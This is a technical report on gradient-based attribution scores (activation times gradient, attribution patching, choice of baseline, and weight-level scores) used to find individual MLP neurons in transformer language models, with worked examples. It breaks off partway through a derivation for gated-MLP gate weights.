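# Gradient-based attribution scores for finding individual neurons in transformer models

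## What a neuron is and what an attribution score estimates

A gradient-based attribution score estimates how much one component of a neural network contributed to one of the network's outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers, use these scores to search a language model for the parts responsible for a particular behaviour. This report covers scores for individual neurons, of which even a small modern model has several hundred thousand. Scoring all of them takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Each score approximates how much the output would change if someone changed the neuron and reran the model.

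### The transformer and its neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write its update at layer i as

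r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the layer's attention block and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network).

Attention carries information between positions. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its plain form, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present it, has two learned matrices with a nonlinear function g between them:

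h = g(W_in x),  m = W_out h

Here x is the residual stream after the attention block has added its output, usually with a rescaling step called normalisation. The function g acts on each coordinate separately. Many recent models use a gated form instead, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe as a variant with one extra matrix:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x,  m = W_down h

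The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

A neuron is one coordinate of h, which in a gated MLP is the vector after gating and before the down projection, W_down. If a neuron's gate row gives 2.0 and its up row gives −1.5, SiLU(2.0) is about 1.76, and multiplying by −1.5 gives an activation of about −2.64. If the gate row gave −3.0 instead, SiLU would be about −0.14 and the activation about 0.21, so the gate would be nearly shut. Large negative activations are therefore normal in a gated model, whereas a neuron with the older ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never has one. This is why Arora and colleagues include a sign in a neuron's label, as in L23/N8079−.

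Each neuron has its own column in W_down. The MLP's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, so a neuron affects the rest of the network only through a single number times a fixed vector. This makes neurons convenient to score. The nonlinear function g also gives a reason to expect single coordinates of h to be meaningful. Without g, one could rotate h by any rotation matrix, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and leave the output unchanged, so no set of axes would be special. Because g acts on each coordinate separately, the rotation no longer cancels. Ferrando and colleagues conclude only that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own.

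The same neuron has a different activation at every token position, and Arora and colleagues treat each pairing of neuron and position as a separate unit. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, computed every neuron's contribution to the correct next token in 100 web documents. In the first layer, the neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half of the time, and scoring only the last token would miss it in those cases.

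### Logits, softmax and the two passes

After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix and gets a logit for each token in the vocabulary, a raw score with no fixed scale. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(w) = exp(ℓ_w) / Σ_v exp(ℓ_v)

Adding the same constant to all logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities.

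A forward pass computes logits from tokens. A backward pass starts from a single number computed from the logits (the target, for example a logit difference) and applies the chain rule through the layers in reverse. This gives the derivative of the target with respect to every intermediate value, including every neuron's activation at every position. A derivative of 0.5 means that raising the activation by 0.01 would raise the target by about 0.005. The simplest attribution score multiplies this derivative by the change in activation that an intervention would make. In the version that compares two prompts, a neuron scores high only if its activation differs between the prompts and the output is sensitive to that difference (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026).

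### The interventions behind the estimate

Ablation is the oldest way to find out whether a component matters. Researchers set the component's activation to zero, or to its mean over some dataset, then rerun the model and record the change in the target. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled, because there is no particular reason to treat zero as a neuron's "off" value. Both kinds of ablation can push the network into states that no real text produces.

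Activation patching takes the replacement value from another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Run the model on a counterfactual prompt, "The Louvre is in", and save the activations. Then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with its saved value, and see how far the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" move. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the effect of component n is

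I(n) = L(x_clean, with n set to its value on x_noise) − L(x_clean)

where L is the target, x_clean the original prompt and x_noise the counterfactual one.

The choice between the two interventions changes which neurons one finds. Ablating a neuron can damage the answer because the neuron helped to represent that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact, or that the subject is the Colosseum. Patching from the Louvre prompt holds the first two constant and isolates the landmark, but it misses components that matter equally on both prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda contrast "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country. An attribution score therefore always estimates the effect of a particular intervention,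 and two scores based on different interventions can disagree while both are accurate.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Single interventions rank neurons one at a time. To judge a selected set S as a whole, researchers ablate many neurons together. The sufficiency test keeps S and ablates all the other neurons; the necessity test ablates S and keeps the others. Papers on circuits (a circuit is a small subnetwork that carries out a task) call these faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues put both on a common scale:

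sufficiency(S) = [m(only S kept) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

necessity(S) = [m(only S ablated) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the target averaged over a dataset, M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every candidate neuron ablated. The scores are normalized so that ∅ gets 0 and M gets 1. An ideal set scores 1 on sufficiency and 0 on necessity. Kept neurons recompute their activations from their inputs in the partly ablated model, so a late neuron is of little use in S without the earlier neurons that drive it.

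Subtracting m(∅) keeps a set of neurons from getting credit for a preference that would be there anyway. For example, Nanda found in *Attribution Patching* that when GPT-2 small has to choose between the names John and Mary, a constant bias term alone raised the logit for John by about 1 relative to Mary, out of a total logit difference of about 3.

An example with two neurons shows why two tests are needed. Suppose that only neurons A and B matter, that the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with both ablated, and that someone selects only A.

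| How A and B combine | Only A kept | Only A ablated | Sufficiency of {A} | Necessity of {A} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, A looks like a complete explanation on the sufficiency test, and the necessity test shows that B is missing. In the second row, the reverse happens. The redundancy in the first row is common in practice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study of GPT-2 small that introduced the two criteria, found a circuit whose logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%. It also found backup attention heads that performed the same function once the main heads were disabled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that an experiment in which changing S changes the behaviour does not show whether other pathways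 would have worked equally well.

The original completeness criterion was stricter than the necessity test. According to *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), it required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after removing any subset K of the circuit. The necessity test checks only the case where K is the whole circuit. This simplification is understandable, since the full criterion would involve 2¹⁰⁰ subsets for a set of 100 neurons, but it can miss errors that cancel out.

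A sufficiency score can also exceed 1. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a kept set of 189 attention heads had a larger margin than the intact model, at 0.89 against 0.55 on one kind of label and 1.26 against 1.14 on another. Presumably some of the ablated heads had been reducing the margin. A score above 1 is therefore a deviation from the model's behaviour and not evidence of a better circuit.

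Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient" and "necessary" for a different pair of experiments. They call a component sufficient if copying its activation from the original prompt into a run on the counterfactual prompt restores the answer. A single late neuron can pass that test because its copied activation already reflects what every earlier layer computed. The same neuron would usually fail the sufficiency test defined above.

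### Why estimate at all

Ablating every neuron in turn would measure each one's true effect, but it takes one forward pass per neuron for each prompt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers for the 8B model, each with an MLP of 14,336 neurons, so a single prompt would need 458,752 passes. Over 300 prompts, the number of training pairs in Arora and colleagues' experiments, the total is about 138 million. Treating each token position separately would require some 9.2 million passes for one 20-token prompt. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-and-position pairs on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

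A gradient avoids this problem because one backward pass computes all the derivatives together. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), for instance, scored every neuron in a candidate layer from one forward and one backward pass, looking for neurons that promote or suppress endless repetition. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. The gradient method therefore takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, roughly 150,000 times fewer than the 458,752 needed for exhaustive ablation of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference is even larger if each position is ablated separately. Using a counterfactual prompt adds one more forward pass to the gradient method.

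Nanda concedes that such comparisons are somewhat unfair, since less naive searches are possible. One can patch whole layers first and split up only those that matter. This helps a good deal when the behaviour depends on only a few layers. It can also mislead, because a layer whose neurons push the target in opposite directions may show almost no effect when patched as a whole.

Attribution scores are faster to compute than patching results but less accurate. A derivative describes the response to a very small change, and the change made by setting a neuron to zero often is not small. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the scores as a filter. They sort the components by the size of the estimated effect, then patch them in that order, largest first, to measure the actual effect. Checking a neuron whose score is too high wastes one forward pass, but a neuron whose score is too low may never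 be checked, which Nanda considers a much worse error.

### A short history

Gradient scores were first used to explain how inputs affect a model's output. Saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2014, mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Researchers then needed scores for internal units in order to prune networks, which means removing parts of a network to reduce the computation it needs. Kramár and colleagues trace the first-order estimate to papers from 2016 and 2017, including one by Molchanov and colleagues. In 2018 Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed conductance, which extends a path-averaged gradient from inputs to hidden neurons, and in 2021 Dai and colleagues used a related score to identify "knowledge neurons" in a transformer's MLPs. Nanda's attribution patching then explicitly connected the gradient to activation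 patching, and in 2023 Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to the connections between components in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. By that time many researchers had given up on single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They had moved to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that rewrite activations as sparse combinations of learned features. In 2026, however, Arora and colleagues found that around a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's choice of verb on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, and that neuron circuits could be as small as those built from SAE features. Within months, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) described a circuit of 18 neurons in Pythia-1B, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) included MLP neurons in a benchmark of attribution methods.

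### The choices that define a score

These papers all multiply an activation, or a change in one, by some kind of gradient, and they still do not compute the same quantity. Anyone who computes a score has to decide:

1. which baseline to compare each activation with: zero, a dataset mean, or the value on a counterfactual prompt;
2. what to score, whether neuron activations, the outputs of whole layers, or weights;
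3. which output to differentiate;
4. whether to take the gradient at one point or average it along a path from the baseline;
5. whether to leave the backward pass as it is or change how gradients flow through the nonlinear operations;
6. how to combine scores over prompts and positions, what to do with their signs, and where to cut off the list.

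## The basic score: change in activation times gradient

The simplest attribution score multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the target's derivative with respect to that activation. It comes from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by a straight line with the same slope.

### Deriving the score

Take one neuron at one token position. Its activation on the prompt is h, and an intervention would replace h with a baseline value b. Let f(v) be the target when the neuron is held at v, with everything earlier in the model unchanged and all later layers recomputed. The intact model gives f(h) and the model after the intervention gives f(b). Expanding f around h gives

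f(b) = f(h) + (b − h)·f′(h) + ½(b − h)²·f″(c)

where f′ is the slope, f″ the curvature, and c some value between h and b. Without the curvature term, this rearranges to

f(h) − f(b) ≈ (h − b)·f′(h)

The right-hand side is the score, activation times gradient, also written (h − h_baseline)·∂target/∂h. The left-hand side is how much the target would fall if the baseline replaced the neuron's actual value. The two passes give us h and f′(h), so we only have to choose the baseline b.

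For example, let h be 3.0, b be 1.0 and the slope 0.5. The score is 1.0, which predicts that a target of 4.0 would fall to 3.0. If the target falls only to 3.2 when the model is rerun, the 0.2 difference comes from curvature. With constant curvature, this error is proportional to the square of the change in activation, so halving the change would quarter the error.

Because the estimate is linear, the scores of all neurons in one MLP layer add up to the estimate for replacing the whole layer. Nanda warns against adding scores across layers. An early neuron may affect the target by changing a later neuron, and the sum would then count the same effect twice.

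### The sign, and why the gradient is not enough

A positive score means that the neuron's present value raises the target compared with the baseline, even if the activation itself is negative. With a zero baseline, a gated neuron with an activation of −2.64 and a gradient of −0.5 scores +1.32. Increasing the activation would lower the target, so an activation far below zero raises the target. Sign conventions vary between papers. Kramár and colleagues subtract the original target from the patched one, so a helpful neuron gets a negative score.

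The gradient alone measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the neuron's activation, not how far that activation is from its baseline. Setting a neuron with activation 0.02 and gradient 3.0 to zero would lower the target by only about 0.06. For a neuron with activation 8.0 and gradient 0.2, the drop would be about 1.6, even though the gradient is fifteen times smaller.

The gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a gated MLP, multiplying a neuron's row of W_up by 10 and dividing its column of W_down by 10 makes its activation ten times larger and its gradient ten times smaller, but the model still computes the same function. A ranking by gradient would nevertheless move this neuron down the list. The change in activation times the gradient stays the same, provided that the baseline is rescaled too.

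Sensitivity is the right quantity for someone who plans to add to the activation. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons to steer in this way, and estimates the effect of adding δ to a neuron's activation, whatever its current value. The first-order estimate is δ times the gradient, so if δ is the same for every neuron, the ranking depends only on the gradient.

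### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is the version of this score with a counterfactual baseline. Nanda runs the model on the original prompt and on a counterfactual prompt, saves the activations from both, and runs one backward pass on the counterfactual prompt. Each neuron's score is

(h_original − h_counterfactual) · ∂target/∂h, with the derivative taken on the counterfactual prompt

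The score estimates how much the target would rise if the neuron's original activation were copied into the counterfactual run. This uses the gradient from the counterfactual prompt. Patching in the other direction, from the counterfactual prompt into the original run, requires the gradient from the original prompt. The change in activation is equally large in both cases, but the gradients can differ a great deal.

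Suppose that neurons A and B are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. If the behaviour requires both neurons, so that the target is A × B, the derivative with respect to A is B, and A scores 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. If either neuron is enough, the target is A + B − A × B, the derivative is 1 − B, and A scores 0 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual. Activation patching on A alone gives the same four scores, because both targets are linear in A when B is fixed. The zeros therefore come from intervening on one neuron at a time, not from an error in the gradient. Nanda argues more generally that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails.

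Saturation is an exception. Suppose the target rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation up to 2 and is flat beyond that, and the neuron is at 5 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching in either direction changes the target by 2. But the gradient is 0 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual one, so the estimates from the two prompts are 0 and 5. Scoring in both directions needs only one more backward pass and would reveal the error here, though not when both prompts lie in flat regions. Other remedies average the gradient along a path or alter the backward pass.

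### Choosing the baseline

The three common baselines correspond to different interventions, and they need different data.

| Baseline | What the score estimates | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The fall in the target if the neuron were switched off | The prompt alone |
| Mean | The fall if the neuron took its usual value | The prompt and a dataset to average over |
| Counterfactual | The part of the difference between two prompts that passes through the neuron | A matched prompt, with its tokens lined up with the original's |

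The choice can reverse a ranking. Take the prompt "The parents", with "The parent" as its counterfactual, and let the target be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Two neurons have these values:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the prompt | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Activation on the counterfactual | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Mean activation over a dataset | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Gradient | 0.4 | 0.6 |
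| Score, zero baseline | 5.0 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Score, counterfactual baseline | 0 × 0.4 = 0 | 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 |
| Score, mean baseline | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 |

With a zero baseline, A looks more than three times as important as B. With either of the other baselines, B ranks first, and with the counterfactual baseline A's score is zero. All of these scores are valid. A adds about 2.0 to the logit of "are" relative to "is", but its activation is the same when the subject is singular, so it cannot be how the model distinguishes singular from plural subjects. A should therefore be counted in a list of everything that supports the answer, but not in an explanation of how the model makes the verb agree with its subject.

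A balanced dataset can remove some of this difference. On the prompt "The parent" the correct answer is "is", so the target changes sign. If the model's slopes are otherwise the same, A's gradient becomes −0.4 and its zero-baseline score becomes −2.0, which cancels the earlier 2.0. B's activation and gradient are both negative on that prompt, so it scores 0.3. Its average over the two prompts is 0.45. Averaging signed scores over singular and plural subjects therefore puts B first even with a zero baseline. Nanda uses the same cancellation to remove GPT-2's constant preference for John over Mary.

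The mean baseline depends on the dataset used to compute it. Averaging over sentences built from the same template preserves what they have in common, so a neuron that is equally active in all of them scores near zero. The same neuron may score highly if the mean is computed over general web text, because its activation may be far above that mean.

### Paired and unpaired data

Counterfactual prompts are easy to write for subject–verb agreement, where changing one noun is enough, but for many other behaviours nobody knows in advance which detail to change. Arora and colleagues therefore scored neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with and without counterfactual prompts, on four kinds of agreement sentences. In the paired setting, each neuron's baseline was its value on the counterfactual sentence. In the unpaired setting, they used only the original sentences and a baseline of zero. In both settings,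 the target was the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

The main findings held in both settings. With unpaired data, circuits of individual MLP neurons still needed considerably fewer components than circuits built from the MLP's output coordinates. Arora and colleagues tested the unpaired selections first by setting everything outside the circuit to its mean, then by setting it to zero, and the overall result was the same.

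These results show that a zero baseline can find useful neurons when no pairs are available. They do not show how much less accurate it is than a paired baseline, because the experiments within each setting compare kinds of components and kinds of gradient. Even the unpaired setting relies on a contrast, since computing the target requires knowing which verb form is wrong. Open-ended text may have no equivalent of the wrong verb form.

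### Matching the baseline to the test

The baseline should be the value the later ablation will use. In the example above, setting A to its mean of 4.5 would lower the target by about 0.2, even though A's zero-baseline score is 2.0. Someone who selected A on that score and tested it with mean ablation might wrongly conclude that the gradient had failed, but the score estimates the effect of setting A to zero, not to its mean.

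The mismatch also distorts sufficiency tests. When A is left out of the selected set, mean ablation holds it at 4.5, so it still supplies most of its contribution and hardly needs to be selected. Zero ablation removes that contribution unless A is in the set. A circuit tested with zero ablation must therefore include components that contribute on every sentence of that type, and will usually be larger.

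An appendix by Arora and colleagues reports results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for finding circuits. The benchmark ablates connections between attention heads and MLP layers by inserting counterfactual values. Its error is the distance between a circuit's sufficiency and 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, and random selection gets 0.74. On Llama 3.1, first-order scores had an average error over five tasks of 0.08 with a counterfactual baseline and 0.15 with a mean baseline. The gap was largest on the easier of two sets of science exam questions (0.11 against 0.28) and small on the harder set (0.18 against 0.20). We would expect this if matching the baseline to the ablation helps. However, the benchmark used only one kind of ablation, so the counterfactual baseline might be better regardless of the ablation. The components were also much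 larger than neurons.

The choice of ablation also affects how well a circuit scores after it has been selected. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-tested the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names. Replacing the rest of the model's activations with values from other prompts gave systematically lower sufficiency than replacing them with means. The difference was statistically significant for ablations of whole components, but not for ablations of connections. Computing the means over larger datasets also gave higher sufficiency. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) responds to this dependence by testing the same attention heads under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is right for every intervention.

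A mismatch between the score and the test is not always harmful. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The test that matched the score replaced those neurons' activations with their counterfactual values. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks from the same cognitive domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. A mismatch probably matters less for large groups of neurons with a large joint effect than for a list of a dozen neurons.

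It can also make sense to choose the ablation first and match the baseline to it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists several objections to mean ablation, including that it can change performance unpredictably and that it removes variation the model may need. The paper still uses mean ablation, partly because it produces much more complete circuits than activation patching. The matching baseline for scoring would then be the mean activation over the same dataset used for the ablation.

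### How linear is a neuron's effect?

Even with a matching baseline, the score is accurate only to the extent that the model's output changes linearly with the neuron's activation. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga measured how the output actually responds to changes in individual neurons. Their *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), which appeared at ACL in 2025, extended the experiments and covers seven models: two sizes of BERT (an older model that fills in masked words) and five language models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

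The prompts were factual questions that the model answered correctly with one token, such as the capital of Japan. For each chosen neuron, Zhao and colleagues shifted the activation by amounts from −10 to +10 in steps of 0.2, reran the model each time, and recorded the probability of the right answer. Each neuron took about 100 runs per prompt, so they sampled neurons at random. They then correlated the shift with the change in probability and fitted a line through the origin, whose slope they called the neuron empirical gradient.

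Zhao and colleagues counted a neuron as linear if the correlation was at least 0.95 in absolute value for shifts within ±2. By this standard, 92% to 97% of the sampled neurons were linear in six of the models, but only 65% were in the other, Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation weakened as the shifts grew and when they moved many neurons together. Even with 4,096 neurons, though, it remained at 0.7 or higher for shifts of up to 0.5 in the two models they tested. They explain these results by the Taylor expansion, since any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance.

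Random neurons are an easy test because most hardly affect the answer. In the original report, the absolute gradients of all neurons in Llama-2-7B summed to 0.36, compared with 129.70 in the much smaller BERT-base. Among random Llama 2 neurons, the correlation even rose with wider shifts, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to noise obscuring very small effects. They therefore also examined the neurons with the largest gradients. In the later version, 88% to 96% of these met the 0.95 standard in the four models tested, so the result does not come only from inactive neurons.

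Three features of the experiment limit what it implies for attribution scores.

A correlation of 0.95 allows considerable curvature. If a shift of x changes the target by x + 0.3x², the correlation for shifts between −2 and 2 is about 0.95. The gradient at zero is 1, so the first-order estimate for a shift of −2 is −2.0, but the true change is −0.8. The original report's stricter threshold of 0.99 would rule out this curve but would still allow x + 0.13x², for which the true change at the same shift is about −1.5.

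The range of ±2 also leaves out the interventions that matter most. In Llama-2-7B, the average activation was 0, but the minimum and maximum, averaged over prompts, were −21.6 and 7.13. Setting a typical neuron to zero changes its activation by much less than 2, but for the most active neurons the change can be several times larger than 2, and these neurons are likely to be near the top of a zero-baseline ranking.

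The measured signs are hard to reconcile with the Taylor explanation. The sizes of the ordinary and empirical gradients had an average correlation of 0.961, but with signs included the average correlation was −0.429. Zhao and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. But as the amount added to an activation gets smaller, the slope of the response has to approach the derivative, including its sign. The interventions probably increased the activation's magnitude, making negative activations more negative, although the paper describes them as plain shifts. The experiments are therefore good evidence that responses are roughly linear and that gradients have about the right size, but they don't justify changing the sign of an attribution score.

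Studies of attribution patching compare the estimate with the real intervention more directly, mostly on larger components. Nanda tested it in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between John and Mary, and found it accurate for attention heads and most layer outputs but poor for the first MLP layer and the whole residual stream. He suspected that the errors came from LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each block, which rescales the residual stream to a fixed size. Patching nearly all of the stream changes its scale a great deal, whereas one neuron's output is a small part of the total. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this with a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate in that version than in the ordinary model, which suggests that the errors come from the other nonlinear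 operations.

Accuracy also seems to depend on the combination of model and task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses the second-order term to predict small errors on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 but large ones in Pythia-410M, a model of similar design. A good match in one model is therefore weak evidence of a good match in another. The paper also proposes a correction that needs at least one more backward pass. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another. One can therefore patch the few components with the largest errors exactly and use the gradient for the rest.

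## Choosing what to score: activations, layer outputs or weights

A backward pass can give the target's derivative with respect to any number in the model, so the basic score can be applied to more than neurons. In an MLP, one could also score each weight, or each coordinate of the output vector m that the MLP adds to the residual stream. With a zero baseline, the scores for a whole layer add up to the same total whether one scores neurons, output coordinates or weights, but the total is divided differently. A few large scores are more useful than thousands of small ones because they give a short list that someone can test.

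### Why the hidden vector has natural axes

Arora and colleagues call the coordinates of the hidden vector h a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful features with individual coordinates.

Nothing similar applies to the coordinates of m. Later blocks read the residual stream by rescaling it and multiplying it by a matrix. One could rotate the whole stream by changing every matrix that writes to it, then undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. RMSNorm, the rescaling step in Llama models, allows this because it divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation leaves unchanged. Its learned scale factors would first have to be moved into the next matrix. The model's answers would stay the same, but each coordinate of m would be a different mixture of the old ones. Optimisers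 that adjust every weight separately may still favour the existing axes somewhat, but the architecture gives no reason to expect a single output coordinate to mean anything.

Scoring neuron activations can give a much shorter list of components than scoring layer outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron's column of W_down has 4,096 entries, few of them exactly zero, so covering the neuron's contribution takes one item in a list of neurons but may take thousands in a list of output coordinates. Each output coordinate also combines contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer, so keeping a coordinate for one neuron also keeps part of what the others contribute.

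### The comparison on subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues measured the difference on a benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used in 2025 to find circuits of SAE features. The benchmark has four sentence templates, and it pairs each sentence with a counterfactual that switches the subject between singular and plural, so that the other verb form becomes correct.

| Template | Original | Counterfactual |
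|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents (are) | The parent (is) |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers (like) | The athlete that the manager (likes) |
| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like (does) | The athletes that the managers like (do) |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars (have) | The secretary near the cars (has) |

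Every template except the simple one contains a second noun, which can differ in number from the verb's subject. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail on "The athlete that the managers like", where the correct continuation is "does".

For each template, Arora and colleagues computed scores on 300 training pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. The components they scored were neurons, MLP output coordinates, attention output coordinates, residual stream coordinates, or SAE features. They used integrated gradients, which here averaged the gradient at ten points between the counterfactual and actual activations, and kept the highest-scoring components. They then used mean ablation to measure the sufficiency and necessity of circuits of many sizes.

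Circuits of MLP output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons to do equally well. The number of candidates cannot explain the difference, since each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as output coordinates.

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons with SAEs used MLP outputs as the "neuron" baseline. Given the result above, much of the apparent advantage of SAE features came from using the wrong baseline.

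The SAEs in the new comparison came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight features for each coordinate of the vector they reconstruct. The reconstruction is only approximate, so Arora and colleagues also allowed the remaining error to enter a circuit if its score was high enough. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features with integrated gradients, but the gap closed with RelP, a scoring method that alters the backward pass. Experiments on the 2B and 9B versions of Google's Gemma 2, with a different collection of SAEs, supported the same conclusions.

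The result holds in two models of different design, so it is probably not specific to Llama. But subject–verb agreement is a narrow behaviour that comes up in almost every English sentence, so a model may well have neurons dedicated to it. Rarer or more complicated behaviours could be spread across more neurons. The tests also measure only how few components control the answer, so even in a small circuit it may be unclear what each component does.

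### Scoring individual weights

The corresponding score for a weight w is w · ∂target/∂w. It estimates how much the target would fall if w were set to zero, by the same first-order argument as for activations.

The formula comes from pruning. SNIP (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) attaches a multiplier of 1 to every weight and differentiates the loss with respect to that multiplier. By the chain rule, this derivative equals the weight times its gradient. SNIP computes it before training, on a single batch of data, and keeps the weights for which it is largest in absolute value. The 2016 version of Molchanov and colleagues' Taylor pruning scored the feature maps of image models by activation times gradient, and a 2019 version scored weights by the square of weight times gradient. Both methods discard the sign, which makes sense for pruning, where the aim is to find weights that hardly affect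 the loss in either direction.

Weight scores and neuron scores are closely related. At one token position, let w_ij be the weight in W_down from neuron j to output coordinate i, and let G_i be the target's derivative with respect to that coordinate. Since m_i = Σ_j w_ij h_j, the derivative with respect to the weight is G_i h_j, and the weight's score is w_ij h_j G_i. Adding up these scores over all of the neuron's outgoing weights gives

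Σ_i w_ij h_j G_i = h_j Σ_i w_ij G_i = h_j · ∂target/∂h_j

The last step uses the chain rule, because the neuron affects the target only through the output coordinates. The sum is exactly the neuron's activation times gradient with a zero baseline. This makes sense because reducing all of a neuron's outgoing weights by 1% has the same effect on the output as reducing its activation by 1%.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −1, and the downstream gradients are 3 and 1. The weight scores are 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 and −1 × 2 × 1 = −2, which add up to 1. Directly, ∂target/∂h is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5, and multiplying by the activation again gives 1. Adding a second neuron, with an activation of 1 and outgoing weights of −1 and 4, shows how output coordinates fit in:

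| | Neuron A (h = 2) | Neuron B (h = 1) | Score of the output coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output coordinate 1 (gradient 3) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Output coordinate 2 (gradient 1) | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Score of the neuron | 1 | 1 | Layer total: 2 |

Each cell is the score of one weight. Adding down a column gives a neuron's score, and adding across a row gives an output coordinate's score. The two neurons' contributions to output coordinate 1 cancel, so it scores zero.

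Taking absolute values before adding breaks the identity. The absolute weight scores of neuron A sum to 5, which no longer estimates the effect of ablating the neuron. This sum also depends on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream. If we rotate the stream so that the first axis points along neuron A's outgoing weights, those weights become about 1.12 and 0, the first gradient becomes about 0.45, and the only nonzero score is 1. The sum of absolute values drops from 5 to 1 while the signed sum stays at 1, even though the model computes the same function.

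#### Incoming weights in a gated MLP

A gated neuron also has two sets of incoming weights. Its activation is h = SiLU(g) · u, where g is the gate row of weights times the input and u is the up row times the input. Since h is proportional to u, and u is linear in the up weights, the scores of the up weights also add up to h · ∂target/∂h. (In models with bias terms, one has to count the bias as another weight.)

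The gate weights are different because SiLU is not proportional to its input. Their scores add up to

[1 + g(1 − σ(g))] · h · ∂target/∂h

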